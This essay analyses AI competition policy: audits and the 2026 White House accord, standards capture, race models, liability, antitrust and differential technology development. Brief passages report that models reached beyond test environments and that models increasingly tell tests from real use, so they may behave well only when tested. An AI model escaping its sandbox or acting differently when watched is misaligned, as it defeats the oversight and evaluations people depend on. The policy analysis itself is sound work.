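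Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) points out that European law relies on companies to check themselves in most high-risk cases. Where a company hires an outsider instead, the outsider has a reason to please the client. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had long chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment with the state regulator, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

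Measuring smoke is easier than measuring whether a model might deceive its users, so the effect may not be the same size in AI. But the incentive is the same, and the remedy doesn't require better ways of testing models.

Some American states have tried to write audits into law. Illinois's SB 315 would require frontier developers to undergo outside audits. California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would require people who carry out AI audits under state law to enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct. A register makes it easier to trace bad auditors, but it doesn't change who pays the auditors.

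### The White House Accord

The federal government has chosen voluntary audits. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The executives represented Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop models, were not represented.

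The companies promised four layers of control:

1. They will monitor their models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that the models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls.
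4. An independent committee of the board will receive the results and oversee the response.

The promise about break-ins had an obvious cause. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

The accord has no penalties. Trump described it as "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to set standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what independence means. An auditor could therefore help design a developer's controls and later approve them, or agree to leave the worst risks out of its report. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from strict rules on qualifications, but her criticism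 would be just as valid from someone without that interest.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December and announced dates. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for their controls, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet. A company that meets these deadlines could hire its auditor a month before it settles what the auditor should check. The White House didn't announce a penalty for missing a date or promise that the public will see the audits.

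Other laws could still give the accord some force. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes a Federal Trade Commission investigation into whether leading AI companies have treated consumers unfairly or deceptively. The commission might have a case against a company that publicly promises an audit and then avoids one. A federal task force is also considering how existing liability law applies to AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) gives a 120-day limit for the task force's report, which should therefore arrive around the beginning of February 2027.

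For now, the accord is best seen as a public list of controls that customers, insurers and courts could later demand. It will affect competition only if they demand those controls, or if each company believes its rivals are keeping their promises.

### Who writes the rules

Critics of standards often worry about regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, searched public profiles and found 143 people who said they worked on JTC 21. Of these, 78 (55%) represented companies or consultancies, 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 came from civil society. Companies with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. One anonymous expert recalled that people from seven countries who supported the same position turned out to have the same manager.

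A company can influence a standard without a majority on the committee. Drafting often starts with no existing text, so a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the first draft. If the committee accepts it, that company has to change very little to comply, while its competitors have to change how they work.

These numbers are uncertain because they include only people who advertised their role. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies, so American firms didn't simply take over the committee. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission said that technical standards need industry's knowledge, and that civil society has more experts in this process than in those for other safety laws. It also defended the process as transparent, although the public can see neither the minutes nor the list of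 members.

The European Ombudsman was not satisfied with that last part of the defence. Its *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, calls for more openness. Publishing members' names and clients would be an easy improvement. The Commission can also write its own specifications if a harmonised standard is too weak. Replacing industry experts altogether would be much harder, because few other people know how the systems work.

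Campaigners have made similar complaints about the code for general-purpose models, claiming that large technology companies had structural advantages from early in the drafting (Agence Europe, *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*). In the United States, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recounts that OpenAI published a complete proposal for federal AI rules on 2 June 2026, one day after a White House order on the subject. The proposal would turn recent and pending state laws into a national framework. This could raise standards across the country, but it also lets a leading developer frame the debate. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that work as a "moat" against competitors.

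### Standards that come too soon

Even an honest standards committee can choose the wrong specification. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. A standard that kept requiring today's tests could certify a model that behaves well only during tests. It could also steer research toward designs that suit those tests. If the tests suit large language models, a developer with a safer but unfamiliar design may find it harder to get a certificate and attract customers.

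Standards can set procedures, such as who must approve a release and how to record incidents, and leave the tests open to revision. The first European standard does this. But a company can follow every required step and still release a harmful system, and JTC 21's chair at the time, Sebastian Hallensleben, acknowledged that a focus on process makes it harder to enforce an outcome. Frequent retesting may help more. Desai describes a new American certification for AI agents, with technical tests repeated every three months.

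Waiting also has drawbacks, because firms and customers settle on defaults in the meantime. Some rules are useful whatever the tests turn out to measure, such as those on auditors' independence, auditors' access to unreleased models and the reporting of failures. It would be sensible to set these early and let pass marks for dangerous capabilities remain provisional until researchers know more about what the tests miss.

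## Prizes, liability and the number of competitors

A developer that passes every audit still has an incentive to finish before its rivals. The strength of that incentive depends on how many rivals it has, how much finishing first is worth, and who pays if something goes wrong. Governments can change all three through competition policy, taxes, purchasing and liability law.

### More firms, less care

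More competitors can reduce safety in a race with a shared danger, even though they usually bring lower prices and better products. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, and safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts a larger proportion of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. In Gan's model, too, an extra laboratory makes each of the others less willing to wait.

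Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. For example, suppose that winning is worth 100 to a firm and a catastrophe costs every firm 100, whoever causes it. With two firms and a 30% chance of catastrophe, each can expect

0.7 × 100 / 2 − 0.3 × 100 = 5.

With five firms that take bigger risks, the chance might be 60%, and each can expect

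0.4 × 100 / 5 − 0.6 × 100 = −52.

All five firms would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while the others carry on as before has an expected payoff of −60, so it stays in. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the economists work, suggests this helps explain why some executives warn about AI while investing billions in it.

Giving each firm more resources, such as cheaper chips, always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below the critical number and more dangerous if it is above. Presumably a firm that expects to gain from AGI spends part of the extra money on protecting that gain, while a firm that races only because of its competitors spends it on getting ahead of them. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, though voters may not like subsidies for a few very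 rich companies. It is also unclear whether today's industry is above or below the critical number.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that other policies can help in some conditions. Firms could be given ways to commit themselves to caution, or the government could enter the race with a project that puts safety ahead of speed. The government's project adds a competitor, but a cautious one that might win, and private firms respond by becoming more careful. UChicago Harris says that Switzerland is pursuing something similar, presumably meaning Apertus, the open model that Swiss public institutions released in 2025. Apertus was well behind the frontier, so it gave private developers little reason to change their plans. To have a chance of winning, a public project would need to spend about as much as the leading firms, and a government that had spent that much might not remain cautious.

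### Releasing too early or waiting for a rival

Competition also affects when firms release models they have already built. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) consider two firms that can each release a model now or test it first. If a released model proves unsafe, the firm withdraws it and pays for part of the damage. If it proves safe, the firm that released first keeps more than half the market after its rival arrives.

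In an example based on their equations, two firms each have a model with a 55% chance of being unsafe. A safe model earns the whole market's profit of €100 million per period and an unsafe one costs €100 million, so an untested release loses €10 million on average. Testing takes one period and finds every fault. The two models are similar, so if one is safe, the other probably is too (their risks have a correlation of 0.8).

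If both firms test first, each can expect €25 million over the two periods. But if releasing first secures 80% of the later market, each firm gains by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. Both then release early, and each can expect only €20 million. If releasing first secures only 60%, both test. At 70%, each does what it expects the other to do, so both may release early only because each fears the other will.

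This rush is more likely when the models are similar. A head start benefits a developer only if its rival also ends up with a safe product to sell, which happens more often with similar models.

Firms can also wait too long to release when tests are unreliable. A release then reveals dangers that the tests missed, so a firm with a similar AI model can learn from its rival's release without taking the same risk. Both may wait for the other to go first, even when they would earn more if both released early. In the theoretical model, firms shift from releasing early to waiting too long as the probability of danger rises. At very high probabilities, they would wait even if they were cooperating.

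This holds only if withdrawing an unsafe model ends the harm, which isn't true once its weights are published. For models that could cause a permanent catastrophe, waiting too long is also a much smaller problem than releasing too early.

To reduce the advantage of being first, Choi and colleagues suggest publicly supporting open models and giving academics more computing power, which could also make research more varied. Supporting open models could partly defeat itself, because if many companies build on the same model, they may all inherit the same flaw.

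### How long first place lasts

Investors expect AI to be extremely profitable. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports valuations of about 75 times annual revenue for OpenAI and 800 times for xAI. But a large market may not create a large prize for finishing first. If several developers will share the market for decades, arriving a month early is worth little more than a month of extra sales. The prize is large only if the first developer to arrive gains an advantage that others can't overcome.

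Choi and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. Users give a developer data for improving its model, and a developer with the best internal model can use it to build the next one faster. An AI agent that has learned a customer's habits is also inconvenient to replace.

So far, first place has changed hands quickly. On 17 November 2025, xAI announced that Grok 4.1 was top of the Arena ratings, and the next day Google announced that Gemini 3 Pro had overtaken it. Sales have shifted more slowly. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% in mid-2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 32%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so its figures warrant some caution.

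The same survey found that only 11% of companies had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier. The leader could lose its position even though few customers left, because so much of the spending was new. If growth slows and customers remain reluctant to switch, a lead will last longer.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models when a lead would grow by itself. He compares two economies, not two firms. The leader has better AI and uses it more widely. Better AI encourages wider use, and wider use produces experience that improves the AI. Without its constant terms, the simplest version of the model has two equations:

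change in technology gap = −a × technology gap + b × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = c × technology gap − d × deployment gap

Here a and d measure how fast each gap closes by itself, for instance through imitation, and b and c measure how strongly each gap widens the other. A head start fades if a × d is greater than b × c. Suppose the technology gap closes at 20% a year and the deployment gap at 10%, so a × d is 0.02. The lead fades if b and c are both 0.1, because their product is 0.01, but grows if both are 0.2, because their product is then 0.04.

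A country could therefore gain a lasting economic advantage even if its AI never improves itself rapidly. Sytsma also finds that a follower achieves much more by acting while the gap is small than by waiting. The fuller model includes hardware and investment, which can strengthen the leader's advantage because a richer country can afford more chips. But it assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that developers keep it under control.

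The feedback is probably weaker between firms than between countries. A lagging firm can raise money from investors who expect it to recover, hire the leader's staff and copy its methods. Lagging countries can do some of this, but less easily. The main exception is AI research, because a leader that automates it and keeps the resulting models private could pull away before rivals had anything to copy.

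Politicians can make the prize look larger than it is. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes President Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." The column describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a country would rationally agree to slow down in fewer situations as the winner's advantage grows. Officials who believe that second place is worthless will bargain as if it were, even if leads turn out to be short.

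### Making first place worth less

Developers could reduce the prize themselves by promising to give part of it away. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which developers would donate a large share of any extremely high profits from AI. The clause was mainly meant to spread the benefits more fairly, but *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that such a clause could also make a race safer.

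They add the clause to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader's safety level, when capabilities are public, is its lead divided by enmity (how much it minds losing). If the winner gives away a share t of its profits, enmity is multiplied by

(1 − t) / (1 − t × d),

where d measures how little the firms value the donations. At 0 a donation is as good to a firm as winning and keeping the money itself, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster. The table shows a race in which the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.9. A payoff of 1 is a safe victory with no donation.

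| Promise | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Second team's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Half, to causes that both value (d = 0.2) | 40% | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Half, to causes that neither values much (d = 0.9) | 63% | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The leader gains by giving half its profits to causes it values, because its AI is then much more likely to work safely. It refuses if it cares little about the causes, so the choice of recipients matters as much as the percentage. Bova and colleagues find that firms have more reason to sign the profit-sharing clause when the race is more dangerous. They also suggest that it take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no firm binds itself alone.

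Enforcing the promise would be harder. A company with such large profits might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI's history is also discouraging. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any further profit going to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025 and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26% instead.

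A tax doesn't rely on developers' promises, but its effect on the race depends on which profits it covers. A 50% tax on all AI profits would halve the earnings of winners and losers alike, so in Gan's model the laboratories would race just as hard. If the tax applied only to the extra profit from winning, a laboratory would accept a month's delay if the delay averted a hazard of at least 5.75%, down from 8.25%. A tax with high rates on exceptionally large profits would come closer to taxing only that extra profit than a flat tax would. However, a national tax wouldn't reduce the prize for foreign rivals, and a government that expected to collect half the prize would have more reason to want its own developers to win.

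Governments can also use their purchases to reward safety rather than speed. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) argues that government and business customers tend to be more cautious than consumers, who often can't judge a product's risks and don't bear all of them. It recommends that governments use their contracts to create demand for safe and secure AI. A developer that earned most of its money from cautious customers would lose more from a reputation for carelessness.

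The sums are small, though. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That maximum is about 0.3% of Anthropic's more recent annualised revenue. Governments may also want fewer safeguards, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet or is in short supply. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Any manufacturer whose vaccine met the specification could qualify for a share of the money based on how much it promised to supply, so the first to qualify didn't get all of it. A government could make a similar promise for AI systems that meet a strict safety test and divide the money among all developers that pass by a certain date. But if the test measured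 only capability, the promise would just increase the prize for building more capable systems.

### Making developers pay for harm

A danger shared by all developers may not slow any of them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that every competitor faces the same loss from a catastrophe, so the loss cancels out when each decides how soon to deploy. This is true only if a developer thinks its own restraint wouldn't reduce the danger. In Gan's model, restraint does reduce it, but each of the three laboratories counts only a third of the benefit. Liability falls on the developer responsible, so it doesn't cancel out in the same way.

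Making a developer pay for all the harm it causes could discourage useful products, because customers receive benefits that the developer can't charge for. Choi and colleagues calculate that a single developer's incentives match society's when

liability = total harm / (1 + C),

where C is what consumers gain for each euro of the developer's profit. If consumers gain €3 for every €1 of profit, the developer should pay for a quarter of the harm. With two competing developers, liability at this level isn't enough, because each still wants to release before the other.

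Liability works less well for the largest disasters. A developer worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the disaster. A start-up with few assets has even less to lose. No one could collect damages after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts.

In the United States, liability for AI still comes mainly from state law, and courts are only beginning to decide how it applies. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product-liability claim against Character.AI to proceed over a teenager's suicide. The parties settled in early 2026, so there is no appeals court ruling in the case for other courts to follow. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents defendants from escaping responsibility by arguing that an AI acted autonomously.

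The new laws on frontier models add little liability. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of revenue for a company that brings in $65 billion a year. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $3 million for repeated violations. Neither law gives victims a general right to sue. The federal task force on liability could still propose stronger rules.

The European Union goes further. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Victims must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was negligent. A court can presume the defect and the causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial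 losses, so a company shut down by a cyberattack might have no claim under it. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made other claims over AI easier to prove.

Insurance could make developers pay some of the cost of a future disaster in advance. An insurer that charges careless developers more gives them a reason to improve before anything goes wrong, and it may require tests before offering cover. CNAS recommends supporting such a market and settling liability through legislation rather than waiting for the courts. However, insurers lack records of past AI disasters, and one flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

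American nuclear insurance offers a partial solution. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each nuclear plant carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care how safely its rivals work, which would reduce the hazard externality. But the act caps the industry's liability, so a pool modeled on it would still leave others to bear part of the cost of the worst accidents.

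The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages, which exceed the actual harm, when an accident shows that a developer risked a much larger one it could not have paid for. The developer would then bear part of the cost of a possible catastrophe while it still had money. But courts would have to estimate how close the accident came to being far worse, and developers would have a stronger reason to hide failures.

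### When rivals want to slow down together

An agreement to slow down would reduce the pressure on all its members, but it could be illegal. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on how much they will produce or when they will launch a product. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over an agreement with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

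Unlike the carmakers, who held back technology that protected the public, AI developers would be holding back technology that might endanger it. That purpose may still not make an agreement legal in the United States. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding for engineering work protected public safety. The court held that arguments against competition itself were a matter for Congress. A general slowdown in AI development might not qualify for an exception under European law, which allows agreements that improve products or promote technical progress if consumers receive a fair share of the benefit and real competition remains.

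Sharing information about dangers is easier to defend under competition law than agreeing on speed. American competition authorities said in 2014 that companies could normally exchange information about cyber threats legally. CNAS recommends similar guidance on when AI developers may coordinate on safety. An agreement on speed would probably need more than guidance, which is why Anthropic's Dario Amodei included an antitrust waiver in his September 2026 call for pacing. Rivals can already lobby together for a government speed limit, because American competition law generally protects joint requests for legislation, even when the companies would profit from that legislation.

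The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies is about consumer protection, so it is unlikely to settle whether developers may agree on the pace of development. But the commission also enforces competition law, and its chairman has warned about safety rules that keep out competitors. A company would take a considerable risk by assuming that he would overlook an unofficial agreement.

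Mergers could reduce the number of racers without any agreement, but customers would have fewer alternatives and probably pay more, and a few executives would control a very powerful technology. CNAS warns that a dominant AI provider could become too big to fail, leaving the government less able to influence it. Having many developers, however, makes it harder to control who has access to dangerous models or to agree on safety practices. Blocking mergers would therefore reduce safety if the models of racing are right, but those models mostly leave out the risks that mergers create.

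Critics of a slowdown say it would protect the companies already in front. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Bueno de Mesquita replies that firms may support common rules because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. A company could make the same public statement with either motive, so its support for regulation is weak evidence of either.

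A limit on the most advanced research restricts the leaders first, while a licence with high fixed costs mainly restricts newcomers. Even a limit on advanced research can help the leaders if it stops followers from overtaking them. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose that any rules target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and that they avoid penalising cautious laboratories or concentrating power in a few companies. A rule that met these conditions could still favour incumbents, but much less than one that required every newcomer to get permission to compete.

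## Steering research towards some technologies rather than others

Competition policy, taxes and liability affect how hard developers race, but mostly not what kind of AI they build. Research funders can try to influence that choice by funding work on some technologies rather than others. Developers do not have to use the results, but the research changes which methods are available and cheap a few years later.

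### Hwang's terrain strategy

The phrase "shaping the terrain" comes from one such proposal, *Shaping the Terrain of AI Competition* (Hwang, 2020), which examines how democracies could compete with authoritarian states, above all China, without giving up privacy or public consent.

His argument starts with the inputs to AI, such as data, computing power and skilled people. Whoever gets these more easily has an advantage but isn't certain to win. For example, a company that runs a website for cat lovers already has the pictures to train a cat detector, while its rival has to buy them.

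Hwang thought authoritarian states had three advantages in AI competition. They already run surveillance systems that collect data, and few laws stop them from demanding more from companies. They can put a new system into use without the public's consent and then improve it with the data it gathers. They also have a stronger motive to invest in AI, because it helps them watch and control their populations. He thought bigger research budgets and foreign talent would help democracies but would not remove these disadvantages.

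But he also thought that the field could be steered, because progress on a problem depends partly on how many researchers choose to work on it, and funders can influence that choice. He therefore argued that democracies should look for problems whose solution would favour them and that companies neglect. Hwang took this rule from Vannevar Bush, whose 1945 report recommended public money for research that the public needs and private sources won't adequately support.

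He proposed three targets, the first of which was learning from less data. Approaches include few-shot learning, in which a system picks up a task from a handful of examples, and simulation, in which, for example, a virtual robot arm practises on virtual objects. A system can also improve by competing against itself, which is called self-play. DeepMind's AlphaGo started with 30 million moves from human games of Go, while its successor AlphaZero needed none.

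The second target was AI that a democratic public would accept. This meant research on fairness, interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers) and privacy, including ways to train a model on data that stays encrypted or never leaves people's phones. Hwang hoped customers would come to expect these features, which would make it harder for firms from authoritarian states to sell abroad.

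The third was research that makes automated surveillance less reliable. Researchers had already caused a vision system to identify a panda as a gibbon by making changes across the whole photo that were too faint for people to notice. Hwang suggested turning such discoveries into free clothing patterns that defeat facial recognition, or software for spreading false data about oneself. If surveillance systems became easy to fool, authoritarian governments would have less reason to pay for them.

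He acknowledged that simulation works only where people understand the rules well enough to imitate them, so it suits robots better than human emotions. He also noted that simulation and self-play both replace data with computing power, which democracies would then have to supply, and that a technique used against police cameras may also work against systems that detect cancer.

### Whether surveillance data helped Chinese firms

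Hwang's main example of the authoritarian advantage was facial recognition. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) provides the best evidence on it. When a Chinese police department hires a facial-recognition firm, the firm gets access to video from the department's cameras. It can then use the video, or an algorithm trained on it, to build products for shops.

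Firms that win police contracts tend to be older and richer than others, so they might release more software anyway. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared only firms that had won such contracts. Of the 7,837 firms they identified, 919 received their first government contract from a public security agency. For 387 of these, the agency was in an area that had recently bought an above-median number of cameras per person. The researchers treated these contracts as rich in data and the rest as poor in data.

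Before the contracts, the two groups' output followed similar trends. Three years afterwards, the firms with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others (95% confidence interval: about 0.8 to 2.9), or 20.2% of the average output before the contracts. These firms also made 2.9 more products for the government, so the extra work for the police didn't crowd out their commercial work. The result held when the researchers left out Beijing and Shanghai, and when they left out contracts from a firm's home province, where political connections could matter most.

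The study measured the number of cameras, not the data that firms received. It counted products without measuring their profits, and the program that sorted them into commercial and government software had a median accuracy of 72%. It compared Chinese firms with one another, so it can't show how far state data put them ahead of American firms. Beraja and colleagues conclude that the data contributed to China's rise in facial recognition. They add that giving data to selected firms could discourage newcomers and slow the whole sector.

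### The strategy six years later

The data advantage has mattered much less for language models, which became the centre of the race soon after Hwang wrote. They gain little from street camera footage and learn largely from text on the public internet, where democracies are at no disadvantage.

His premise about deployment was less accurate. Hundreds of millions of people took up chatbots without any government forcing them to, while Chinese developers had to show regulators that their chatbots avoided forbidden subjects. The stronger motive to invest didn't make much difference either. Stanford's AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $9.3 billion in China and $109 billion in the United States, so private investors, at least, put in far more money in the hope of profit than out of a wish to control a population.

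The field did turn out to be malleable, but companies changed it, and in a direction Hwang hadn't planned for. In May 2020, a month before his report, OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, its paper on GPT-3. The model could often do a new task after seeing a few examples, which is what his first target called for. It could do so because it was very large and OpenAI had trained it on about 300 billion tokens of text. This approach sharply reduced the data needed for each new task but increased the data needed to build the model. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on almost 50 times as much text as OpenAI had used for GPT-3.

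Hwang had expected companies with plenty of data to neglect few-shot learning. They solved much of it as a by-product of making models bigger.

Hwang's warning about computing power was his best forecast. AlphaZero needed no human games, but DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate the games AlphaZero played against itself. Reasoning models have gone further in substituting computing power for human data. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by rewarding it for correct answers to problems that a computer could check, without first training it on step-by-step solutions written by people. Techniques like this make chips scarcer relative to data, and the United States has more chips and can restrict their export. The technology therefore developed in a way that suited at least one democracy, as Hwang wanted, but mostly without the public research programme he proposed.

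Interpretability has attracted private money. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own teams, and the start-up Goodfire raised $50 million for such work in 2025. Hwang had already noticed companies investing in it because doctors hesitated to trust systems they couldn't understand. He held that governments should fill gaps, so the case for public funding was weaker here than his list of targets suggests. Customers have not insisted on interpretability, and they buy the leading models even though none can reliably explain how it reached an answer.

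As for the third target, researchers at the University of Chicago released a program called Fawkes in 2020 that subtly altered people's photos so that facial-recognition systems trained on them would fail. People downloaded it more than 500,000 times. But Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed in 2021 that it gave a false sense of security. A person alters a photo once, and it then has to fool every system built later, including those designed to defeat the alteration. People can change the patterns on their clothing as cameras change, but a protester has no safe way to check whether a new pattern works. Hwang was right that nobody would find a complete defence against such attacks, but that doesn't mean people can rely on them when a mistake could lead to arrest.

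### Getting protection to arrive first

Differential technology development means judging technologies by their effect on danger, whereas Hwang judged them by the kind of state they would favour. Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002), and Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned it into advice for research funders and regulators in *Differential technology development* (2022). They suggest delaying technologies that increase a particular risk and bringing forward those that reduce it. A later version of the paper calls this *Risk-sensitive innovation*.

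People following the two approaches can judge the same project differently. Hwang wanted interpretability research partly because it would speed up the adoption of AI, which could be a drawback for someone worried about AI itself.

The approach responds to the technology completion conjecture, a pessimistic view of bans which holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg reviews past attempts to ban or control technologies and finds that none fully succeeded. They worked best when a technology needed large, visible facilities, when few people wanted it, or when a single authority could enforce the rules. The American attempt to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s failed largely because code crosses borders easily.

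Even if a dangerous technology is bound to arrive, people may be able to influence which other technologies exist by then. Sandberg points out that vaccines didn't have to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

He distinguishes three kinds of protective technology.

| Kind | How it reduces the danger | Example | Possible counterpart in AI |
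|---|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Modifies the dangerous technology | Code locks on nuclear weapons | Training a model to refuse to help attackers |
| Defensive technology | Leaves the dangerous technology alone and limits the harm | Seat belts and airbags | Tools that repair software before attackers find the flaws |
| Substitute technology | Provides the same benefit with less danger | Solar power instead of coal | A narrow scientific model in place of a general one |

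Sandberg's clearest example is post-quantum encryption. A powerful enough quantum computer could break most of the encryption in use today. Mathematicians foresaw this and began designing methods that should resist such a computer. NIST published the first three finished standards in August 2024.

It isn't enough for the new encryption to arrive just before the computer, because an eavesdropper can record messages now and read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as a sum. Let x be the number of years that information must stay secret, y the years it takes to replace the old encryption, and z the years until a quantum computer can break it. Some secrets will leak if

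x + y > z.

Suppose a hospital must protect records for 20 years, needs five years to replace its systems, and expects a capable quantum computer in 15. A record sent just before the replacement should stay secret until year 25, but an eavesdropper who kept a copy could read it from year 15. To prevent this, the hospital would have to finish the replacement ten years earlier, even though its new encryption already arrives ten years before the computer.

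Quantum-resistant encryption is an unusually easy case because people could see the danger from quantum computers decades ahead, and because work on the new encryption does almost nothing to speed up those computers' development.

It is often much harder to tell what a technology will do. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. His superiors saw no significant military value in the work, and censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design a stealth bomber.

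Protective technology may need only one willing funder. If nine agencies wrongly reject a useful project, the tenth can still pay for it. This is one advantage over trying to hold back a dangerous technology, which requires everyone capable of developing it to agree not to. The more of them there are, the more likely one is to go ahead by mistake.

### How an early start can fix a direction

Timing also matters because the first technology to arrive can be hard to displace. It attracts investment, and regulators write rules with it in mind. It may benefit from network effects, in which each new user makes it more useful to the others. Its makers become better at producing it, which economists call learning by doing. A common rule of thumb for manufactured goods is that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles.

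Suppose there are two designs for a machine. The first unit of design A costs $100 million and the first unit of design B $80 million, and both become 20% cheaper with each doubling. B is the better design at any equal level of experience. But if the navy has already bought 16 units of A, that is four doublings, and A costs

100 × 0.8⁴ = $41 million.

A customer who compares prices will buy A at $41 million rather than the first B at $80 million, and that purchase makes A even cheaper. B's cost would fall to $41 million by its eighth unit, but someone would have to pay extra for most of the earlier units.

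The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that an early lead helped light-water reactors dominate nuclear power. These reactors use ordinary water to cool the core and slow neutrons. The US Navy chose the design for submarines, where a compact reactor mattered more than cheap electricity, and its first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955. America's first large civilian plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, followed in 1957 with a reactor adapted from plans for an aircraft carrier. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen plants at fixed prices. They may have lost close to $1 billion on them, but they gained more experience with light-water reactors than anyone had with any other design. More than four fifths of the world's power reactors are now light-water reactors.

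Cowan reported that many engineers considered other designs better. This is difficult to prove because the other designs never had as much money or practice. Britain backed gas-cooled reactors, and they were very late and over budget. The case shows fairly clearly that a military buyer with unusual needs can set the direction of a civilian industry, but less clearly that the world ended up with the wrong reactor.

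Solar power is the more encouraging case, since governments supported it on purpose. A German law of 2000 guaranteed about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour of solar electricity for 20 years, over three times what households then paid for power. Other countries had similar schemes, and demand grew. Sandberg reports that the price of solar panels fell by about 20% each time the total shipped doubled. At that rate, a roughly thousandfold increase in shipments (ten doublings) cuts the price by 89%. According to Our World in Data, the inflation-adjusted price per watt fell from about $106 in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019. Subsidies don't explain the whole fall, because lower prices also increased demand and manufacturers benefited from other advances.

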